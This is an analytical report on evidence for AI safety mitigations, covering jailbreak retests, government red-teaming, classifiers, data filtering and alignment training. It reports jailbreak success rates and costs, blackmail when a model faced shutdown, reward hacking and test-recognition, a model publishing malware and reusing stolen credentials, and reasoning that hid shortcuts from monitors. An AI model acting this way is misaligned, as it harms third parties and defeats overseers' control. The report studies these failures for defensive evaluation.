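A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Tumors don't do this, but some engineered products have. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. Repeating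 the same test would then produce the same misleading result.

The theory behind AI mitigations is also young. Even mature theory doesn't guarantee success, since most drugs still fail in Phase II after decades of research on the diseases they target. Djulbegovic and colleagues found no sign that advances in biology had made trial results more predictable over half a century. AI researchers know far less about why models behave as they do than drug researchers know about disease, so they will often be wrong about why a mitigation should work. Cheap testing partly makes up for this, because developers can learn by trial and error what they can't predict from theory.

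Trial and error doesn't work for the worst outcomes because nobody can safely observe them. Developers have to measure stand-ins, such as answers to dangerous questions or behavior in a simulated emergency. A stand-in can improve while the real outcome gets worse, as happened in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predict death and the drugs suppress them. A randomized trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Doctors found the mistake because they could count deaths. If a mitigation made a simulated catastrophe less likely but a real one more likely, AI developers might have no similar count to reveal it.

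### Matching the field to the mitigation

AI's advantages and disadvantages affect different claims, so they don't cancel out. Because AI systems can be copied and retested with little effort, it is much easier to find a measure that has some effect, or a useful effect on common problems. Adaptive attackers, models that recognize tests, and unobservable outcomes mainly weaken the claim that the effect is enough to prevent severe harm. A developer can therefore be optimistic that a new filter will reduce casual misuse but doubt that it will stop a determined group with months to prepare.

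The best comparison also depends on the type of mitigation. Rules for staff are most like checklists and social programs, while training methods are more like drugs. Classifiers get quick feedback, as web experiments do, but they also face attackers, as computer security does, and the attackers matter more as the possible harm grows. A measure that removes an ability from a model, so that nobody has to detect bad requests, might work as well as a security key if the removal is complete.

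Only some of the fields in the table have a true success rate. For the others, the table gives the results of the best-known measure.

| Field | Result | Definition of success | Closeness to AI mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social programs | About 10% | Effect judged useful | Close for staff rules, distant for software |
| Drugs (Chancellor) | 6.7% of programs entering Phase I | Approval for a disease | Fairly close for training methods, but with no strategic opponent |
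| New medical treatments (Djulbegovic and colleagues) | Slightly over 50% | Any advantage over the established treatment | Distant, because earlier tests and ethical rules select what reaches a trial |
| Web features (Kohavi and colleagues) | 8% to 33% | Improvement in the company's main measure | Close for common, visible problems, distant for rare misuse |
| Surgical checklist | No rate; deaths fell 47% in the pilot and 8% in Ontario (not significant) | Fewer deaths | Close for staff rules |
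| Phishing training (Ho and colleagues) | Small benefit in 2 of 4 randomized workplace studies | Fewer clicks on fake emails | Close in having opponents, distant in relying on people's attention |
| Seat belts | No rate; 45% lower risk of death | Fewer deaths among front-seat occupants | Distant, because crashes don't adapt and outcomes are easy to count |

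## How have safeguards against misuse of AI fared under independent tests?

Other fields can only suggest a prior for AI mitigations, but safeguards against misuse have their own track record. Three times since 2018, researchers have retested a batch of published defenses with attacks designed for each defense.

The first two batches of defenses were meant to protect image recognition systems from adversarial inputs, such as pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the system mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Six failed completely, one failed partly, and two held. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested 13 more, and none performed as well as originally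 reported.

The third batch consisted of 12 defenses meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested these defenses and broke all 12. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but in the retest over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them.

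Altogether, 2 of the 34 defenses (about 6%) held, meaning that they gave the protection their designers claimed. This rate counts only sufficient effects, so some of the other 32 may still stop casual attackers. A defense that holds can also be weak. With the better of the two, a system correctly labeled only 47% of attacked pictures from a standard set.

The designers had mostly tested their defenses in good faith, but it is hard to attack your own work as inventively as a stranger would, even if you know about the problem. The designers of the 13 defenses in the 2020 batch had tried to tailor attacks to them, and their results still didn't hold up under independent tests.

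### Which defenses get retested?

The 34 defenses aren't a random sample, so 6% may be too low. Researchers tend to retest defenses they suspect are weak, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs partly for their value as teaching examples. A researcher who fails to break a defense also has little to publish. Suppose 30% of all defenses are sound, and researchers retest 20, break 14 and fail to break 6. If they publish all 14 breaks but only one of the six failures, 1 of the 15 defenses in the published results, or 7%, will have held.

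The 2018 batch has less of this problem because Athalye and colleagues examined every defense at the conference that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of it, except those with a mathematical guarantee. Two of the nine held up. That rate of 22% is probably a fairer estimate than 6%, but so few cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

Most of these defenses were also research prototypes. Commercial products might do better, because a company that sells access to a model can spend far more on its safeguards and can change them after an attack.

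### Four leading models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared four companies' flagship models in July 2026 by running 1,500 prepared attacks against each (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program assembled 1,000 of these at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got the model to help with more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

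| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Two of the four models withstood the expert's attacks, but 77% of the attacks worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards at $24. The paper's cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

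The counts of successful attacks on Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When people checked a sample of the automated grading, they found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate, so some successful attacks may have produced instructions that don't work.

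The two zeros are weaker evidence of security than they seem. The test would not have counted an attack that worked on half of the requests in every domain, although half of the answers might be enough for an attacker. FAR.AI also fixed all its attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, which tend to be more powerful. In an earlier FAR.AI study, a stack of filters that had stopped every conventional attack failed against 71% of attacks designed for it. Timm and colleagues therefore treat their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is easy to break, but one that passes may still be insecure.

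In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Including this result with the other four, safeguards held in two of the five models. This share matters less to the public than whether any model is both capable enough and badly protected, because an attacker needs only one.

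### What government testers found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, bypassed the safeguards every time in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two of the platforms produced feasible plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. The staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

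GAO's zero of four is compatible with FAR.AI's two of four because GAO set a much lower bar for the attacker. Its staff needed only one usable plan per platform, rather than an attack that worked on most requests in a domain, and they had hours to respond to each refusal. They also tested earlier models, at least in Claude's case, since Anthropic didn't release Fable 5 until June.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. The tests had no comparison group working without AI, so this time saving is an estimate. The trial with novices in a virus laboratory showed that such estimates can be wrong.

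The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested far more systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. By the demanding standard that a safeguard succeeds only if skilled attackers can't find any universal jailbreak, the success rate up to late 2025 was zero.

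### Classifiers trained on written rules

The safeguards with the best published evidence include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules for what content to block or allow. For example, the rules might allow questions about household chemicals but forbid instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, in many styles and languages, and the developers train two classifiers on these examples. One screens what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through.

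When someone finds a gap in the safeguard, the developers can repair it quickly by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect many real attacks.

In the first test, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version. That version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% without classifiers to 4.4%, and increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

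That is a large effect, but someone making 16 independent attempts would still have about an even chance of getting through. In February 2025, Anthropic put the lenient version online and invited the public to break it. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The lenient version did not match the prototype's good record, perhaps because it was more lenient and perhaps because more people were attacking it.

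*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a later, improved version of Anthropic's classifiers, which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

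Outsiders carried out many of these attacks, but Anthropic designed the tests and published the results, so the tests are not fully independent. Soon afterward, in February 2026, researchers at AISI reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI left this type of attack out of its comparison five months later, so Claude Fable 5's clean result there doesn't show whether Anthropic has fixed the problem.

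### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Classifiers are useless against attackers who can remove them, as anyone running an open-weight model can, because its weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. Attackers can also easily undo the model's refusal training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

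Data filtering might survive such tampering, because tampering can't unlock knowledge a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing biology text that could help with weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and were about as good at everything else. They withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely withstood more than a few dozen. The fine-tuning used 300 million tokens (pieces of words), which the University of Oxford (2025) equates to as many as 25,000 scientific papers.

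A later test was less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in proteins. The filtered models were noticeably worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

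The two results may not conflict, because 10,000 training steps cost little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the attack on the language models, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100, a standard AI chip. Renting the chip for that long would cost perhaps $20 to $30. The language models therefore withstood an attack that was probably cheaper than the one that undid the filtering in the largest protein model, and an attacker with $1,000 might have succeeded against both.

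The $80 covers only the chip, and an attacker also needs the right data and some skill. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That argument requires filtering to protect against people who are willing to tamper with the model, so the low cost of removing that protection from protein models is still a serious problem.

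Filtering training data may be more useful for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can restrict fine-tuning. But such models can often search the web, where they may find the information that was filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

### What repair and retesting achieve

The outlook is better for safeguards that developers have repaired after outside attacks. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the second system's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

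Seven hours is still only one working day for an expert, which a determined group could easily spare. The improvement will stop many casual users, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own testers. The comparison also covers only two systems, in the domain that companies defend best.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attacks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, instead attributes the 40-fold improvement to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers.

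The FAR.AI results fit this explanation. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so. We would expect this pattern if xAI, the company behind Grok, had concentrated on biology. DeepSeek seems not to have fixed even a published weakness before releasing its next model.

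Developers can sometimes repair a safeguard quickly after it fails a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received several versions of the model, including one without its biological classifiers. An early copy of that version rarely refused a set of requests about evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. SecureBio reported the problem within four days, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

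The versions with all their safeguards had refused these requests throughout because the classifiers made up for the failure of the refusal training, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness. However, OpenAI knew which weakness it had to fix, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier, so the perfect score is much weaker evidence about requests that SecureBio didn't try.

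Repairs and other updates also make old test results less reliable. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Over a month in the fall of 2026, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. This made the model more useful, but a change could make it less safe just as quickly, and a test from before the release would not detect that.

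This evidence doesn't prove that retesting causes the improvement, because companies that invite outside testers probably also spend more on safeguards in general and might have improved anyway. The pattern is still useful for predicting whether a safeguard will hold. First published results have been a poor guide, and a safeguard that has survived several rounds of outside attack is more likely to hold than one that only its designers have tested.

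### The evidence for five kinds of safeguard

GovAI sorts current practice against extreme misuse into five kinds of safeguard, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it helps | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Models lost the targeted knowledge and kept most of the rest (*Deep Ignorance*; Maiwald and colleagues) | About $80 of fine-tuning undid it in protein models |
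| Post-training, such as refusal training | GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in one test after a repair (SecureBio) | Fine-tuning removes it cheaply from open-weight models |
| Monitoring, including classifiers | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own test | Experts have still found universal jailbreaks |
| Access control | No measured effect in any of these tests | Account suspensions didn't stop GAO |
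| Evaluation before release | An outside test led OpenAI to fix a weakness before launch (SecureBio) | It reduces risk only if the company acts on the result |

Monitoring has the strongest evidence of a large effect, and testers have attacked it the hardest. Data filtering has had fewer tests, but these were unusually informative because researchers could train the same model with and without the filter.

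Access control has the least evidence on how well it works, even though companies rely on it for some of their most dangerous capabilities. It could be very effective, depending on how well the company checks applicants and whether approved users share their accounts. An independent tester could measure the quality of the checks fairly easily by submitting 100 applications with false credentials and counting how many the company approves.

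## How have attempts to make models behave better fared?

Filters and refusal training protect against people who misuse a model. Other measures are meant to keep the model itself from behaving badly, for example by cheating on tasks, deceiving its developers or harming someone to reach a goal. Most of these measures don't have to resist an outside attacker, which is the biggest problem for misuse safeguards. But a model can sometimes tell when it is being tested, so its good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use.

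### Blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where the model read emails suggesting it would soon be shut down. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

Anthropic came to believe that Claude's blackmail threats originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now says it has fully removed the behavior from newer models. Its explanation is plausible, because adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training had the opposite effect.

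The measured rate of blackmail fell from as much as 96% to zero, a far larger effect than those in the trials of social programs, and the improvement has lasted beyond a single model. This is probably the clearest success so far in changing how models behave. The true rate may still be above zero, since even 1,000 runs without blackmail would be compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, but a model with that rate would be much safer than one with a rate of 96%.

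The success is also narrow. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but describes new kinds of misconduct. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. The training's large effect on the behavior Anthropic knew about is weak evidence about its effect on behaviors nobody had tested for.

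### Training tasks that reward cheating

Much of a model's training consists of attempting tasks and receiving a reward for success. If a task is flawed, the model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on whether reward hacking makes a model behave worse elsewhere. Researchers trained a model in the class of Claude Opus on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have.

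In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It would also give advice on building bioweapons if doing so satisfied a grader. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

The two versions differed only in the extra training, so this is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misconduct and that removing them should help. We can't infer from the experiment how much it would help, because the experiment used only flawed tasks, while most tasks in ordinary training are sound.

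Anthropic has also added training aimed directly at good conduct, partly because of an incident with Claude Mythos 5. In a cybersecurity exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

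Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found that more alignment training reduced it on a test kept out of the training. The problem has generally declined across the company's released models. In a simulated replay of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

That is a large improvement, although several things changed between these models, so the new training may not account for all of it. The improvement is also far from sufficient. If a model takes a harmful action in 30% of independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten runs is 97%. Companies run exercises like this thousands of times, so they still have to make sure the connection is closed.

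### When a model recognizes the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of both real situations and tests. After further training, it recognizes 95% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise acts as it did before. Its rate of misbehavior in tests falls from 10% to 0.5%, an apparent reduction of 95%, although its behavior in real use hasn't changed.

This is a realistic worry, because models do reason about who is watching. In one sample of reasoning published by OpenAI, a model instructed not to write code considered doing so anyway, then decided against it, apparently because someone would be able to see. In another, a model facing an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. A developer who tests only under obvious supervision would overestimate how often a model like the first obeys.

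This doubt applies especially to the blackmail tests. Newspapers around the world covered them, so newer models' training data probably includes the story, and the models may recognize it. A stronger test would present the same conflict in new stories, then compare the runs in which the model seemed to detect a test with those in which it didn't.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the replay of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have refused in a real one. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement while attacking real systems, so the statement is weak evidence that a model would refuse.

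Anthropic tested how much Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation mattered by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because of this stated belief. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less dependable check, because models don't always write down what leads them to act.

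### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Penalizing a model for planning to cheat can backfire, as an accident at Google shows. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the language would have thought the penalty was working.

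If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 silent. The number that a person could not detect by reading the reasoning would have quadrupled.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and in that run talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty made the model less open, though it comes from only one small run of each kind. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, because models often learn to take more of them during training anyway.

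### Interrupting agents that are about to fail

Another intuitive measure is to have a second model watch an agent and step in when something is going wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox*, looking at ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, rather than misconduct. They trained a small "critic" model to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing run about 94% of the time.

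When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or let it stand and added a warning. The researchers tried each method with and without a correction for overconfidence, which made four versions. They compared each version with the same agent working alone, using three agents and three sets of tasks. The table shows the agents' success rates without the critic and with the most successful of the four versions.

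| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that take several steps (HotPotQA) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed on their own. Elsewhere it made no difference or did harm, and MiniMax lost 25 to 30 percentage points.

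An accurate critic can do harm because an interruption has two effects. It rescues some runs that would have failed and ruins some that would have succeeded. If *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot on 50 of the household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The formula still gives a gain of 4.5 points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56) because there were so few successes to ruin. With the same *r* and *d*, the critic would do more harm than good for any agent that failed less than 82% of the time.

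Even a critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the HotPotQA questions by just 4 to 8 points. In one test on these questions, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time with the critic and 49% of the time when it was interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps that led an agent that was about to succeed to abandon a correct answer.

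The only statistically significant gain, Qwen's 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014), is less certain than it looks because it is the best of 12 combinations of agent and version on the household tasks. If the critic had no effect and the 12 results were independent, at least one would have a *p*-value this low about 16% of the time. The losses of 25 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

The pilot is the most useful part of the study. It took few resources to run, and its fifty tasks were enough to predict whether the critic would help Qwen on the household tasks. Someone who wants to interrupt agents that seem about to misbehave could run a similar pilot to measure how much legitimate work the interruptions ruin.

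### A tool that lost to a simpler one

Some researchers hope to detect a model's bad intentions by examining its internal activity. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people understand, such as deception. AI companies invested heavily in the technique, partly because such features could serve as alarms.

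In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared detectors built from the features with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and need much less compute to train. The team expected the feature-based detectors to cope better with unfamiliar cases, so it tested both kinds on jailbreaks absent from the training examples. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

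The sparse autoencoders might have looked like a success if the experiment had not compared them with linear probes, because a detector can be much better than nothing and still not be worth using. The experiment also showed that linear probes were effective and needed little compute.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found several tasks on which sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper, so it was not a fully independent check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with either study. It tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features.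 Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring what a model has learned, where a linear probe is little help because someone must specify in advance what it should detect.

### What survives in real use?

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave as it did in the PyPI incident. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

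AISI, an outside tester, also found serious misbehavior when it gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The exercise encouraged persistence, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary users should see such behavior much less often.

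Nobody knows how much less often models misbehave after these attempts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

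These cases show that the behavior occurs outside simulations, but not how often. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing of similar severity beyond four incidents it already knew about, including the one with PyPI. That rate of less than one in 100 million is almost meaningless as a measure of good conduct, because in most of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anything. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the model could have done harm, as AISI's test did.

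Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the website cases by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This will prevent similar accidents in those tests, but it doesn't change how the model would behave if it had access.

### Measures that companies fail to apply

A measure can also fail because the company doesn't carry it out. Anthropic tries hard not to train models on their written reasoning, for the reason Google's accident illustrates, but it discovered that several configuration errors had caused it to do so in a fraction of its training runs. So at least two leading companies have made a mistake they knew to avoid.

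By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken instructions or rewards for cheating. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. But some flawed tasks had stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms.

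The company has also acted promptly on warnings. In February, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, a sign that it was trying to please a grader. They discarded three days of training, which was expensive, and changed the tasks.

Safeguards can also be missing when a company uses its own models. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers sometimes have good reason to switch safeguards off, to measure what a model can do without them. But Anthropic has said it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker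 protections.

Gaps in where a measure is applied can matter more than how well it works. Suppose a measure prevents 90% of harmful actions wherever it is active, but is active only in uses that account for 40% of the risk. It then prevents 36% of the harm overall. Raising its effectiveness to 99% would bring this to about 40%, while applying the original version everywhere would bring it to 90%.

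### Why they failed, and who tested them

Rossi traced the failures of social programs to a wrong theory of the problem, a wrong idea of how the program would affect it, or poor delivery. All three also occur in attempts to make models behave better.

| Failure | Rossi's source | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes | Wrong theory: the features may not match the model's own concepts | Google DeepMind's team, with later support from outsiders |
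| Interruptions lowered agents' success | Wrong idea of the effect: the critic predicted failures well, but agents reacted badly to correction | The researchers who built the critic |
| A penalty hid shortcuts | Poor delivery: the penalty applied to the reasoning by accident | Google |
| Flawed tasks stayed in training | Poor delivery: reviewers dismissed correct warnings | Anthropic |
| Models attacked real systems in tests | Poor delivery: one barrier failed or was missing, and other safeguards were off | The companies, and AISI in one case |

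Some of these failures have more than one source. Google's penalty would probably have backfired even if someone had applied it to the reasoning on purpose, in which case the failure also came from misjudging the penalty's effect. The attacks on real systems also reflect the models' own behavior, for which Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

Delivery is the source in three of the five rows, so having identical copies of a model protects these measures less than we might expect. But we can't estimate how common each source is from five selected cases.

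Very few of these studies had an independent tester. AISI tested Mythos 5, and Korznikov and colleagues checked a technique that others had developed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. In the other cases, researchers studied their own company's models or their own methods. This is a bigger concern for the successes than for the failures, which a company has little reason to exaggerate. The best results here, the disappearance of blackmail and the benefits of alignment training, rest mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

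## How should a prior be combined with a test result?

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 filters, of which 100 have a useful effect and 900 have none. This 10% base rate is about the same as for social programs. The test has 80% power, so 80 of the 100 useful filters pass. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so 45 of the 900 useless filters also pass. Of the 125 filters that pass, 80 (64%) are useful.

The same arithmetic works for a single mitigation, with the base rate as its prior:

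P(works, given a pass) = (prior × power) ÷ [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. Passing the test raises a 10% prior to 64% and a 50% prior to 94%. If the false-positive rate is 20% instead of 5%, a pass raises the 10% prior to only 31%. In the example, 20 useful filters and 855 useless ones fail, so a filter that fails has about a 2% chance of being useful.

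At the 5% significance threshold, a useless filter has a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that a filter is useless, given that it passed, is 36% in the example. Many people confuse the two, and Kohavi and colleagues found the mistake in books about A/B testing and in the documentation of A/B testing software. They use a false-positive rate of 2.5%, because only half of the chance errors in an ordinary two-sided test look like improvements. That would raise the 10% prior to 78%, but few tests of AI mitigations are as clean as a web experiment.

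Odds make it easier to see how much a test contributes. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A pass multiplies these odds by the test's power divided by its false-positive rate, here 80% ÷ 5% = 16, which gives odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. With 20% power, a pass multiplies the odds by only 4, and a fail lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9%.

Passing a second test multiplies the odds by 16 again, which brings the probability to 97%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) likewise found in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication makes a positive finding in medical research more likely to be true. But the second test's errors must be independent of the first's. A useless filter that passed because of biased scoring will probably pass again under the same scoring.

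### Why useless mitigations pass

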